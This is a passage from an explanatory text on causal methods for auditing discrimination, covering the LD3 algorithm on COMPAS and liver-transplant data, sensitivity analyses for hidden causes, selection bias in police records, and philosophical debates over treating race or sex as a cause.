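In this example, more debt never helps an applicant. The natural direct effect assigns each applicant the debt they would have had if white, so lenders deny nobody and the effect is zero. The interventional effect assigns the same debts at random, so half of the second group gets high debt. Lenders would deny those people if they were Black but not if they were white, so the effect is 25 percentage points.

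A gap of 1.9 points remains after a rough adjustment for the applicants' finances. The true direct effect could be larger, smaller or zero.

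## Wrong graphs, hidden causes and selected samples

More records narrow the interval around an estimate, but they don't correct an estimate of the wrong quantity. This error can happen because the graph shows the wrong parents for the decision, the data lack one of the real parents, or the data cover only people who had already been selected.

### Where the graph comes from

The simplest source for the graph is a set of rules. *Decomposing Discrimination* takes constraints from American credit law for its graph of mortgage lending. No arrow may run from the lender's decision to anything earlier, and the debt-to-income ratio and credit score must each have an arrow into the decision. The audit agency that Xu and colleagues describe also relies on regulation.

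Rules describe how lenders should decide, but a loan officer may ignore something on the official list or respond to something that isn't on it, such as an accent. In the first case, a graph based on the rules includes an extra variable, which is mostly harmless because adjusting for one that precedes the decision usually only reduces precision. In the second case, the graph omits a parent of the decision, which can bias the score.

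If nobody can supply a reliable list of parents, an analyst can try to learn it from the records. Maasch and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, called LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination). It doesn't learn the whole graph, only which variables are parents of the decision and whether the protected attribute is one of them. It starts with a list of candidate variables and tests whether they are statistically independent of the attribute and the decision:

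1. It discards candidates that are unrelated to both the attribute and the decision.
2. It discards candidates that are related to the decision overall, but not among people with the same value of the attribute.
3. It sets aside candidates that are unrelated to the attribute overall, but related to it among people who received the same decision.
4. It tests whether each remaining candidate is related to the decision when the attribute and all the other candidates, including those set aside, stay fixed. If so, the candidate is a parent.
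5. It tests each candidate from step 3 in a similar way, with the attribute, the parents from step 4 and the other set-aside candidates fixed.
6. It tests whether the attribute and the decision are related when the parents from step 4 stay fixed. If so, it concludes that the attribute is a direct cause.

Suppose the toy university's file lists each applicant's major, test score, school and height. In the first set of figures, height is related to admission only because men are taller, so step 2 discards it. Because admission is a collider, test score and school are related to gender among admitted students but not among all applicants, so step 3 sets them aside. Major passes step 4. Test score passes step 5, but school doesn't, because it makes no difference once the test score is fixed. In step 6, gender and admission are unrelated within each major, so LD3 finds no direct discrimination.

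Each candidate goes through at most four tests in the first three steps and one more in step 4 or 5. LD3 therefore needs at most 5k + 1 tests for k candidates, or 101 for 20. An algorithm that learns the whole graph may have to test each pair of variables within strata of many different subsets of the other variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added.

In exchange, LD3 relies on more demanding tests. Step 4 holds nearly all the candidates fixed at once, and just ten binary variables make 1,024 strata. Many of these will contain only a few people, so the test can easily miss a real parent.

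### What LD3 assumes

LD3's guarantee of correct results with enough data depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the file contains no descendants of the decision. Enrolment, for example, stays related to admission whatever other variables are held fixed, so step 4 would wrongly classify it as a parent. An analyst can usually meet this assumption by removing variables that describe anything after the decision.

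The second assumption is that the data include every parent of the decision. Hidden variables elsewhere in the graph are not a problem. This is weaker than assuming there are no hidden common causes, as many discovery algorithms do, but it is still a strong assumption for data on decisions made by people.

LD3 also needs faithfulness, so it can fail if effects cancel out, even approximately. In the second set of figures, the toy university favoured men with low test scores and women with high ones. Step 6 doesn't hold test scores fixed, and within each major men's and women's admission rates differ by at most 0.4 points. With 2,200 applicants, LD3 would almost certainly report no direct discrimination, although every stratum has a gap of at least five points.

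### Three algorithms on the same records

Maasch and colleagues compared LD3 with two other algorithms, PC and LDECC. PC begins with a link between every pair of variables, deletes a link if it finds some set of variables that makes the pair independent, and uses colliders to work out the directions of the remaining links. LDECC also uses colliders but searches only around one chosen variable.

Their first dataset covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS gave the Black defendants an average risk score of 5.37 out of 10 and the white defendants 3.74. According to arrest records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years.

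Each algorithm ran at three significance levels (0.5%, 1% and 5%) and supplied a set of variables to adjust for. Positive numbers mean that Black defendants have higher scores or more rearrests:

| Algorithm | Direct effect on risk score | Direct effect on rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 0.69, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 points |
| PC | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 5.8, 5.9, 0.4 points |
| LDECC | 0.71, 0.71, 1.56 | 1.2, 0.6, 8.2 points |

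The estimates for the risk score mostly agree, even though the graphs differ. The developer of COMPAS states that the program uses juvenile delinquency. LD3 always identified juvenile delinquency as a parent of the score, but PC and LDECC never did. The one outlier, 1.56, comes from a run of LDECC that adjusted only for whether the charge was a felony and so left nearly all of the raw gap of 1.63.

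For rearrest, the estimated effect depends on the graph. PC at the two stricter levels adjusted only for the number of prior offences and found a significant effect of almost six points. At 5% it also adjusted for age and sex, and the effect disappeared. LDECC at 5% adjusted for age and sex but not for prior offences, and found an effect of eight points. LD3's estimates are stable and never significant, but its graphs are less stable. At two of the three levels, step 6 identified race as a direct cause of rearrest. This could be because race has opposite effects in different strata, or because the test gave a false positive with few cases in some strata.

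None of the 137 questions behind the COMPAS score asks about race, according to a 2016 report by ProPublica, the news organization that published the data. An auditor who could run the program and change only the defendant's race would therefore get a discrimination score of zero. Yet *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) also concludes that race is a direct cause of the score. Its estimates, from weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest, put Black defendants' scores 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people. This gap more likely comes from answers that COMPAS uses but the public file lacks. Weighting and matching can't balance those missing answers, and LD3 doesn't solve the problem either, because its second assumption fails here.

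The second dataset covers adults waiting for a liver transplant in the United States. Maasch and colleagues estimated the direct effect of sex on whether a patient received a liver, at significance levels of 1% and 5%:

| Algorithm | 2017–2019 (21,101 patients) | 2020–2022 (22,807 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 3.3, 2.5 points | 3.2, 3.2 points |
| PC | 4.6, 4.9 points | 3.7, 2.8 points |
| LDECC | 4.9, 4.8 points | 3.2, 3.2 points |

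All twelve estimates are significant. In the earlier period, PC and LDECC adjusted for almost nothing. PC found no parents other than sex at the 5% level, so its estimate of 4.9 points is the raw gap. Its graph also had an arrow from weight to sex, which can't be right. LD3's lists always included official criteria such as disease severity, age and region, which is a good reason to prefer its estimates. LD3 was also far faster, running at most 75 tests in about a tenth of a second, compared with 36,000 to 73,000 tests in four to nine minutes for PC.

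The three algorithms don't confirm each other independently, because they all use the same file and so miss the same unrecorded variables. They can also share a weakness in the tests. None of LD3's lists of variables includes height, although the file records it and men on the waiting list were about 14 centimetres taller than women. Earlier research that the study cites links women's lower access to livers partly to height. If height matters beyond weight, part of LD3's three-point estimate is an effect of height.

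### Partly known graphs

Data often don't determine the direction of an arrow. In that case, discovery algorithms return a partly directed graph, in which some links have no arrowhead. An analyst can pick one of the possible graphs and assume it is right, or account for all of them.

Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, accounts for all the possible graphs when training a classifier. The user first sorts the variables into clusters. For a physically demanding job, these might be gender and nationality, physical test scores, medical results, and education. An algorithm then learns the links between clusters, which takes far fewer tests than learning those between individual variables. Where a link's direction is unknown, the method lists every set of clusters that could be the parents of the protected attributes, and adds more clusters if a back-door path is still open.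 At least one of these sets is valid for adjustment in each possible graph. The method calculates how much the predictions depend on the protected attributes after adjusting for each set, and trains the classifier to reduce the largest of these values.

The user can declare some features admissible, such as the physical test scores, and the method then holds them fixed. Effects through any other variable count as unfair, so the method estimates a direct effect only if every mediator is admissible.

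In simulations with linear relationships between 45 variables in 15 clusters, the classifiers' average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two methods that use graphs of individual variables. The results varied so much between datasets that this difference may not mean much. The advantage was clearer on real German credit data (0.065, compared with 0.082 and 0.151). But measuring unfairness in real data requires a graph, and Chikahara used graphs from earlier studies, so this result depends on the accuracy of those graphs.

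An auditor of past decisions could use the same idea and report the lowest and highest score over all the adjustment sets that remain plausible. For rearrest in the COMPAS data, the scores from the nine runs range from 0.3 to 8.2 points. Ruling out the sets that omit prior offences or age would narrow the range to between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The range wouldn't account for error from a variable missing from every set. Chikahara's method likewise assumes the features have no hidden common causes.

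### How large a hidden cause would have to be

Suppose a factor that isn't in the file raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and within some stratum it is 10 points more common among men than among women. Even if the lender treats men and women alike, it will approve 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 points more of the men. In general, if the factor has the same effect on both groups,

estimated score = true score + (effect of the factor) × (its frequency in the comparison group − its frequency in the protected group)

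An auditor can use this to discuss an objection. The toy university's score for low-scoring computer science applicants was 6 points. The university might reply that its committee also considers work experience. If experience raises the chance of admission by 20 points, it would have to be 30 points more common among the men to account for the whole score. If it raises the chance by 60 points, a difference of 10 points would be enough. The auditor has to judge whether such numbers are plausible, and people who know the applicants may help.

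E-values make a similar calculation with ratios. Let R be the ratio between the two groups' adjusted rates, with the larger rate on top. A factor that is a times as common in one group as in the other, and that multiplies the rate by b, can produce a ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the strength that a and b would both need to produce R:

E = R + √[R(R − 1)]

In the New York mortgage study, a direct effect of 1.9 percentage points on top of white applicants' denial rate of 9.5% gives a ratio of about 1.20 and an E-value of 1.68. An unrecorded trait could explain the whole effect if it were 1.68 times as common among Black applicants as among white applicants and multiplied the denial rate by 1.68. *Decomposing Discrimination* treats values well above 2 as a sign of robustness and describes 1.68 as modest. The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.1 points, has an E-value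 of about 1.11.

The E-value assumes the worst case, where everybody in one group has the factor. A rarer factor has to be stronger to explain the same effect. If 10% of white applicants had a credit problem that was missing from their files and tripled the chance of denial, the problem would have to be about 2.2 times as common among Black applicants to explain the effect.

The study also defines the factor's link to race too loosely, because it holds only neighbourhood characteristics fixed and not the applicants' finances. By this definition, talent would be harmless in the earlier management-track example because it was unrelated to sex across the firm, yet it badly biased the score among people on the track. The analyst therefore has to judge how common the factor is among people who share the same values of everything the score holds fixed, which is much harder to guess than how common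 it is overall.

### Shares of variation

For linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a version in 2020 that uses shares of variation. Let r_A be the share of the remaining variation in the protected attribute that the hidden factor explains, after taking account of the recorded variables. Let r_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the decision that it explains, after also taking account of the attribute. The size of the bias is then

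√[r_Y · r_A / (1 − r_A)] × (standard deviation of Y left unexplained) / (standard deviation of A left unexplained)

where the two standard deviations are those that remain before the hidden factor enters the regression.

The toy university is a useful test because we know the true effect. In the first set of figures, an auditor who adjusted only for test scores found a gap of 10 points, all of it due to the choice of major. Major explains 25% of the variation in gender but only about 3.4% of the remaining variation in admission. The unexplained standard deviations are 0.47 for admission and 0.5 for gender, so the bias is √(0.034 × 0.25/0.75) × 0.47/0.5 = 0.10, which is the entire gap. Major can produce this much bias, despite explaining so little of the remaining variation in admission, because it is so closely related to gender.

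Few people have any intuition for such shares, so analysts often use a recorded variable as a benchmark and ask what would happen if the hidden factor were as strong. This would be falsely reassuring at the toy university, where the hidden factor is related to gender but the only recorded variable, the test score, is not. A hidden factor like the test score would cause no bias, even if it were three times as strong. The benchmark is informative only if the hidden factor and the recorded variable are related to the protected attribute in similar ways.

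In 2024 Maresa Schröder, Dennis Frauen and Stefan Feuerriegel derived bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity when there are hidden common causes. In the kind of model they build on, the analyst has to judge only one number, Γ, which is the most that knowing the hidden cause could multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to one group rather than the other. The model doesn't limit how strongly the hidden cause can affect the decision, so the bounds allow for the worst case.

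For the low-scoring computer science applicants, a quarter of whom are men, Γ = 1.1 turns the score of 6 points into a range of about 3 to 9. With Γ = 1.2, the score could be zero, because the men's true rate could be as low as 31.5% instead of 36%, and the women's as high as 31.5% instead of 30%. A hidden factor that shifts the odds of being a man by only 20% could explain the whole score, but only if it nearly determined who got in. When the auditor knows that the factor has a limited effect on decisions, the simple product at the start of this discussion gives a narrower range.

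None of these methods can show whether a hidden factor exists. They are most useful when someone names a specific factor, because people can then debate how common and how important it is.

### Variables with errors

A variable in the data can also be inaccurate. Suppose 40% of the protected group and 20% of the comparison group have poor credit. A lender approves 80% of people with good credit and 40% of people with poor credit, regardless of group. It therefore approves 64% of the protected group and 72% of the comparison group. Adjusting for credit should remove the whole 8-point gap.

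Now suppose the auditor's file records credit correctly for only four people in five. Among people listed as having good credit, 14% of the protected group and 6% of the comparison group actually have poor credit. Among those listed as having poor credit, the shares are 73% and 50%. The lender's approval rates then differ between the groups by 3.4 points among people listed as having good credit and 9.1 points among those listed as having poor credit, or 5.9 points averaged over the protected group. Adjusting for the faulty record removes only about a quarter of the gap, and the rest looks like direct discrimination, even though the errors are equally common in both groups.

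Errors that differ between groups can instead hide a direct effect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai stress that reliable figures exist only for arrests, not for crimes committed. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a Black defendant will on average have committed fewer offences than a white defendant with the same number of prior arrests. If policing were equal after release, the Black defendant would therefore be less likely to be rearrested. The near-zero effect of race on rearrest in LD3's analysis could thus conceal unequal policing that continues after release.

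What counts as an error depends on what the decision-maker saw. COMPAS uses a defendant's recorded history, so that is the right variable for an audit, even if the record is a poor guide to past behaviour. The lender in the example, by contrast, saw people's actual credit, which the auditor did not see.

### The dispute over police records

Police departments keep records of the people they stop, but usually not of those they see and leave alone. In 2020 the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that this can invalidate studies of racial bias in the use of force. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the Black and white people in the records aren't comparable.

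Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people, and 100 in each group behave in a seriously suspicious way. The officers stop all 200 of them, along with 300 of the other Black people but none of the other white people. In serious cases they use force against 50% of the Black people and 40% of the white people. In minor cases they use it against 20% of the Black people, and would use it against 10% of white people if they stopped any. The records then show force in 110 of 400 stops of Black people (27.5%) and 40 of 100 stops of white people (40%). Someone comparing these rates could conclude that officers treat white people more harshly, even though officers are ten percentage points more likely to use force against a Black person in either kind of case.

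Both race and behaviour affect whether someone is stopped, so the stop is a collider, and the file includes only people who were stopped. Knox and colleagues concluded that records like these can't reveal the effect of race without implausible assumptions, such as that there was no discrimination in the stops themselves. They suggested that the problem extends well beyond the use of force.

### A second decision by somebody else

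Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that the problem is less serious when a different person makes the later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the police report on an arrested person and decides whether to press charges. The officer perceived the person's race before the arrest, but the prosecutor perceives it only afterwards, from the file. In principle, someone could change the race recorded in the file before the prosecutor reads it, without affecting the arrest. The arrest and the report are therefore background facts for the prosecutor's decision, not consequences of the "treatment".

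The effect they define is the difference in charging rates, among people who were in fact arrested, between a world in which the prosecutor perceives them all as Black and one in which the prosecutor perceives them all as white. To estimate it they need overlap and a condition called subset ignorability:

Y(z) is independent of Z, given X, among people who were arrested

Here Z is race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y(z) is the charging decision the person would get if the prosecutor perceived race z, and X is everything else in the file. Put plainly, arrested Black and white people with the same X must not differ in anything else that affects charging. The effect is then

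Σ_x [P(charged | Black, x, arrested) − P(charged | white, x, arrested)] · P(x | arrested)

This is the average discrimination score over the people arrested. (A charge is the unfavourable decision, so a positive number again means that the protected group does worse.)

The condition is weaker than the one Knox and colleagues had in mind because it allows the arrests to be discriminatory. Suppose officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, so that the report describes strong evidence for 80% of the white people arrested but only 50% of the Black people. Prosecutors charge white people in 80% of strong cases and 30% of weak ones, and Black people in 90% and 40%. Overall, they charge 70% of the white people and 65% of the Black people, so the discrimination is not visible in the raw rates, as with the use of force. But an analyst who has the reports can compare cases of equal strength and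 find the correct gap of ten percentage points in both strong and weak cases, without any data on the people whom officers let go.

An analyst without the reports would get the wrong answer, so Gaebler and colleagues describe the danger as ordinary omitted-variable bias. Subset ignorability would fail if prosecutors saw witness statements missing from the analyst's file and those statements were more often available in cases with white suspects. As before, the assumption requires the file to contain the decision's parents, but now only for the people who were arrested.

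Gaebler and colleagues apply the method to charging decisions in about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. They recommend comparing only the kinds of cases that include both races, and then calculating how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result. Restricting the comparison this way excludes offences for which officers arrested people of only one race, and those arrests may have been the most discriminatory.

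Researchers have carried out the intervention on the file. In a field trial by Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, prosecutors made real charging decisions from police narratives with the suspect's race masked. Another group gave prosecutors hypothetical cases that differed in the suspect's race.

### What the reply leaves out

The score for the prosecutor doesn't include discrimination by the officer. If officers describe the same behaviour as more threatening when the suspect is Black, a prosecutor who takes every report at face value scores zero, even though more Black people face charges as a result. Gaebler and colleagues accept this because they want to isolate the prosecutor's own contribution. The alternative is to estimate a total effect, which is how the outcome would differ if the person's perceived race were changed before the arrest and everything afterwards could change too. Arrest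 records alone can't identify that effect, since some of the people arrested would not have been arrested if the officer had perceived a different race.

They add that a total effect also needs a starting point. An effect measured from the arrest takes the stop as given, and one measured from the stop takes as given which neighbourhood the officer was patrolling. This is a fair argument against treating any starting point as neutral, but the choice still matters. A study of the prosecutor's office and a study of the whole path from the street to the charge can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same county.

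Similarly, the liver transplant data cover only patients on the waiting list, so they can't show whether doctors refer men and women to the list equally often. Subset ignorability doesn't fix a sample selected by the decision under examination or by its consequences, such as a file that contains only charged cases.

The reply is weakest for the use of force, the case that started the dispute. The officer who uses force has usually also made the stop, and so has already seen the person. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that an officer's impression might sometimes change during an encounter, such as when a driver's licence shows an unexpected name, but they concede that in many such cases it is hard to imagine changing race partway through. Even if one could, the comparison would need a record of how each person behaved. In the example with 2,000 people, an analyst with such a record could find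 the ten-point difference in serious cases, but could not tell whether race affected the use of force in the 300 minor stops, because officers never stopped a white person for the same behaviour.

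## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause, and which variables may be held fixed

The discrimination score compares do(A=1) with do(A=0). It is clear how to carry out both interventions when A is a drug, but much less clear what a researcher would have to change when A is race or sex, and some scholars think no coherent change exists.

### From manipulation to meaning

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if the same unit, such as a person, could have been either exposed to it or not. A pill can be a cause because a patient who took it could have gone without it. Holland concluded that race can't be a cause in an experiment, because a person can't change race and remain the same unit. He and Donald Rubin summed up the idea as "no causation without manipulation".

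Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem, which is that people have a race from birth and nearly everything else about them comes later. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and finds that a bank will lend him $50,000 without collateral or identification. But there is no white Eddie Murphy with the same schooling, humour and speech, because he acquired these while living as a black man.

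The practical impossibility of changing someone's race or sex is not, on its own, a strong objection to treating it as a cause. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet it is clear what that experiment would involve. An intervention can also be clear but irrelevant. Editing a fetus's genes might change the future child's appearance, but a candidate who was turned down for a job last week isn't asking whether they would have been hired had they lived their whole life as someone of another race.

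Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits don't settle the matter. Her own objection, which she developed with the philosopher Lily Hu, is about what race and sex are. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set it out as an argument with three premises:

1. People suffer direct racial discrimination only if their race causes others to treat them worse.
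2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if one can intervene on it separately from the other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
3. Race is a social construct, made up partly of those other variables, so one can't intervene on it separately.

If all three are true, causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

The second premise follows from the do-operator, which replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others alone. Most of the dispute is about the third. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it by distinguishing causes from constituents. A rock causes a window to break, and the two are separate things. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms are instead what a water molecule consists of, so removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that is no longer water. They argue that sex is similarly made up of social facts,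 such as the association of mathematics with men, and that the arrow from gender to major in the admissions graph therefore wrongly implies that gender would mean the same thing without such facts.

How much this matters depends on which theory of race is right. According to some theories that Mossé and colleagues describe, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. A name or a school is then at most a sign of race, and the third premise fails for both. According to other theories, race depends partly on a person's social position, such as their employment and housing conditions. An application form contains a lot of such information.

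The objection also affects predictions about a whole population more than scores for individual applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change a constituent for an individual, since someone can be a Catholic and never attend Mass. But they deny that Catholicism would mean the same thing if all Catholics stopped attending. Similarly, if women chose majors exactly as men do, electrical engineering would no longer be a male subject, and admissions committees might respond to gender differently. Today's admission rates are therefore a doubtful guide to how many women a university would admit in that world. A score for one applicant, however, requires changing only one application, so society stays as it is, including whatever the committee associates with men and engineering.

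Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a further objection, which applies even to a single application. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The score for earlobes could be as large as the score for sex, but only sex shapes people's schooling, careers and standing in society. The score doesn't show why one effect is a personal quirk and the other a serious wrong. That seems correct, but a law that lists protected attributes makes this distinction before anyone calculates a score. It is harder to decide what it means to change sex and nothing else.

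### A changed name and a women's college

In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The intervention is clear because the researchers changed only the names.

Kohler-Hausmann doubts that giving a Black and a white applicant the same credentials keeps everything except race the same, because an employer may interpret those credentials differently. Suppose both résumés list a high school diploma. American cities have long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma comes from a worse school. The researcher could specify a mostly white school, an integrated school or a test score, but the employer would also interpret each of these differently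 for a Black applicant than for a white one. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials.

An employer may guess the quality of an applicant's school from the applicant's name. Swapping the name is still a well-defined intervention, but the guess affects what the result means. The employer is using race to make the guess, so it is reasonable to count it as part of the direct effect. The score then combines this kind of guesswork with dislike of a racial group, and a name swap alone can't separate them.

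A women's college is a more difficult case. Suppose an employer interviews applicants with otherwise similar qualifications at these rates:

| College | Women's interview rate | Men's interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Women's | 15% | No applicants |

Changing "Emily" to "Greg" leaves a résumé from a mixed college plausible, but on a résumé from a women's college it produces an application that hardly any man would send, much like the record of a female "husband" in the Adult data. The employer's response to that application might reflect confusion rather than a view about men.

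The researcher could instead change the name and replace the women's college with an equally good mixed one. The interview rate would then rise from 15% to 30%, a score of 15 points. The first method treats the college as a separate fact about the applicant, while the second treats it as something that goes with being a woman. Both interventions are clearly defined, but the researcher has to decide which changes "only" sex.

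Weinberger discusses a similar example from a paper by Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he were a woman with the same spouse, he would be married to a man and would keep the job. If he were a woman in a same-sex marriage, he would be married to a woman and would lose it. Whether changing his sex changes the decision therefore depends on whether the comparison holds fixed his spouse or the fact that the marriage is same-sex.

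No causal graph can remove this ambiguity. If the employee's sex changes, either the spouse's sex or whether the marriage is a same-sex one must change too. An analyst has to choose which, and that choice determines the score.

### Perceptions, elements and signals

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause is the race the decision-maker perceives, rather than the applicant's own race. A researcher can change what an employer sees. Anything the applicant did before the employer saw the file is then background that the analyst can hold fixed. This approach fits the prosecutors in the previous section well, since they learned a suspect's race from the police report. The score measures how strongly a decision-maker responds to perceived race, given everything already in the file.

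It therefore matters whether a variable was set before or after the decision-maker perceived the person's race or sex. In a lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analysed forms from 20,059 stops to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. The judge objected that the expert had not accounted for differences such as how drivers behaved towards the deputies. But the deputies had already seen the drivers by then, so a driver's behaviour, or a deputy's description of it, could be an effect of perceived ethnicity, and adjusting for it could hide discrimination.

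Some decisions have no such moment. Kohler-Hausmann points out that police commanders who decide where to send patrols always know the racial composition of the neighbourhoods.

Weinberger objects that perceived race can't replace race in a causal graph, because an employer's perception doesn't explain why an applicant had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications years earlier. But the graph can include both variables, with race affecting qualifications and perceived race affecting the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly distinguish a protected attribute from the proxies available to an algorithm, such as a name or visual features.

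Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that tests based on perceived race still need a theory of race and a theory of fair treatment. Kohler-Hausmann had argued in an earlier article that an applicant's perceived race influences how employers read the whole list of credentials, so they don't see a neutral list and then add race to it.

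Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", with elements such as names, neighbourhoods and dialects. Some of these are easy to change, so a researcher can measure the effect of one at a time. The score then describes the effect of that element, which can be very different from the effect of race as a whole. Suppose an applicant has a Black-sounding name and an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and the employer rejects everyone with either. Changing only the name or only the address has no effect, but changing both gets the applicant an interview.

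Weinberger adds that viewing race as a bundle doesn't explain why experimenters change names as they do. Replacing one Black-sounding name with another also changes an element of the bundle, but it doesn't test for racial discrimination. The experiment works because the name signals race, so the researcher changes it to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. Before their experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether people associated the names with race. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American in birth records but which survey respondents did not recognize as such.

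On this account, the score measures the effect of race through whatever reveals it to the decision-maker, with qualifications held fixed. The researcher would change both signals for the employer who looks at names and addresses. The same idea covers studies in which nobody deliberately changes a signal. For example, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't identify drivers' race in the dark. More racially unequal stops by day would suggest that officers respond to race when they can see it.

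Weinberger also considers the view that signals matter only if they are accurate. On this view, a white applicant rejected by an employer who mistakenly thought the applicant was Black would not be a victim of racial discrimination, which Weinberger admits is controversial. Perceived race seems better for judging the employer, because the employer applies the same rule whether or not they identify the applicant's race correctly.

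Mossé and colleagues reject the assumption that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal model. They compare race to colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, one model can treat red as the cause of pecking, and a more detailed model can treat crimson and scarlet as causes instead. Red doesn't cause an object to be crimson, so the two don't belong in one model as separate causes. In the same way, race can appear in one model and names, appearance and schooling in a more detailed one. A rule they call an alignment specifies which combinations of these details count as which race. Changing race then means changing some of the details, so it is no longer a problem that one can't change race while holding them all fixed.

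But the alignment supports a single "effect of race" only if different ways of changing the details have about the same effect on the decision. An auditor can partly check this. If changing names shifts an employer's callback rate by eight percentage points but changing photographs shifts it by two, the auditor should report both figures rather than choose one and call it the effect of race.

None of these replies determines whether the women's college counts as part of sex. Weinberger says that what counts as a signal depends partly on sociological and moral questions, and Mossé and colleagues say that people can challenge an alignment on empirical and moral grounds. Part of the objection therefore still holds, because a researcher who clearly defines an intervention and measures its effect still has to justify calling it a change in race or sex alone.

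Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the experiments isolate race. She imagines sending a man and a woman to job interviews with identical résumés and identical skirts. If employers prefer the woman, people will disagree about whether this is sex discrimination, even though both wore the same clothes. Weinberger replies that a claim of discrimination would still be much weaker if the employer would have treated the person similarly had they been another race. Both points seem right. We need moral judgement to choose the comparison, but we can't use it to work out how the employer would have acted.

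### A mediator that may be biased

The analyst faces a similar choice about variables that clearly aren't part of race or sex. Traag and Waltman define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias at some step. If gender bias reduces the number of papers women publish, and universities promote people by counting publications, then promotion involves a gender disparity but no gender bias. They say that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that can't be answered from data.

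The lawsuit *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* shows how much can depend on this. The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, described a male Asian American applicant who was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission. Kohler-Hausmann quotes the report's estimates of that applicant's chances with all other characteristics unchanged:

| Treated as | Chance of admission |
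|---|---|
| Asian American | 25% |
| White | More than 36% |
| Hispanic | More than 75% |
| African American | More than 95% |

The comparison with white applicants gives a score of at least 11 points, but analysts must choose what to include in "all other characteristics". The two sides' economists disagreed about whether to include a personal rating that Harvard itself assigned to applicants, and the estimated effect on Asian American applicants depended on whether they did.

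Suppose, for example, that a university gives a high personal rating to 30% of white applicants and 20% of Asian American applicants with the same academic record. It admits 40% of applicants with a high rating and 10% of those with a low one, whatever their race. It therefore admits 19% of the white applicants and 16% of the Asian American applicants. The score is three percentage points if the analyst leaves the rating out and zero if they hold it fixed.

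Two quite different processes could produce these figures:

- The rating accurately reflects letters of recommendation, and 30% of the white applicants and 20% of the Asian American applicants have strong letters.
- In both groups 30% have strong letters, but the staff give a high rating to only two thirds of the Asian American applicants who have them.

If the analyst's data don't include the letters, the two processes produce identical records of race, rating and admission, so no statistical test on those records can tell them apart. In the second case, holding the rating fixed hides the discrimination, just as holding a biased interview score fixed did in an earlier section.

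The error can be worse if the final committee also reads the letters. As with the management track in an earlier section, adjusting for the rating could then make a fair committee appear to favour the Asian American applicants.

As an experiment, the university could ask its staff to rate the same files again with names and other signs of race removed. If the share of Asian American applicants with a high rating rose from 20% to 30%, this would be strong evidence for the second process. The auditor could also treat the rating as a decision and calculate a discrimination score for it, which requires data on what the staff read.

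Even then, teachers may write weaker letters for some groups. Whether they do is a factual question about an earlier decision, and it may raise the same problem again. People can also disagree about whether a university should judge personal qualities at all. Better data wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what admission is for.

Courts choose which variables to hold fixed when they decide whether people are "similarly situated". Kohler-Hausmann describes a challenge to Project Exile, a programme that moved gun cases from state to federal court, where defendants faced longer sentences. About 90% of the defendants were Black. The programme moved cases from Richmond and Norfolk, where the jury pool was about 75% African American, to a federal court where it was about 10%. There was evidence that a prosecutor had said one aim was to avoid "Richmond juries".

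The court rejected the comparison because the defendant hadn't identified similar white defendants who had stayed in state court. The government said it had chosen the cities because of their violent crime. If so, the city may be a legitimate variable to hold fixed. But if prosecutors chose the cities for the racial makeup of their juries, holding the city fixed removes the effect the court should examine.

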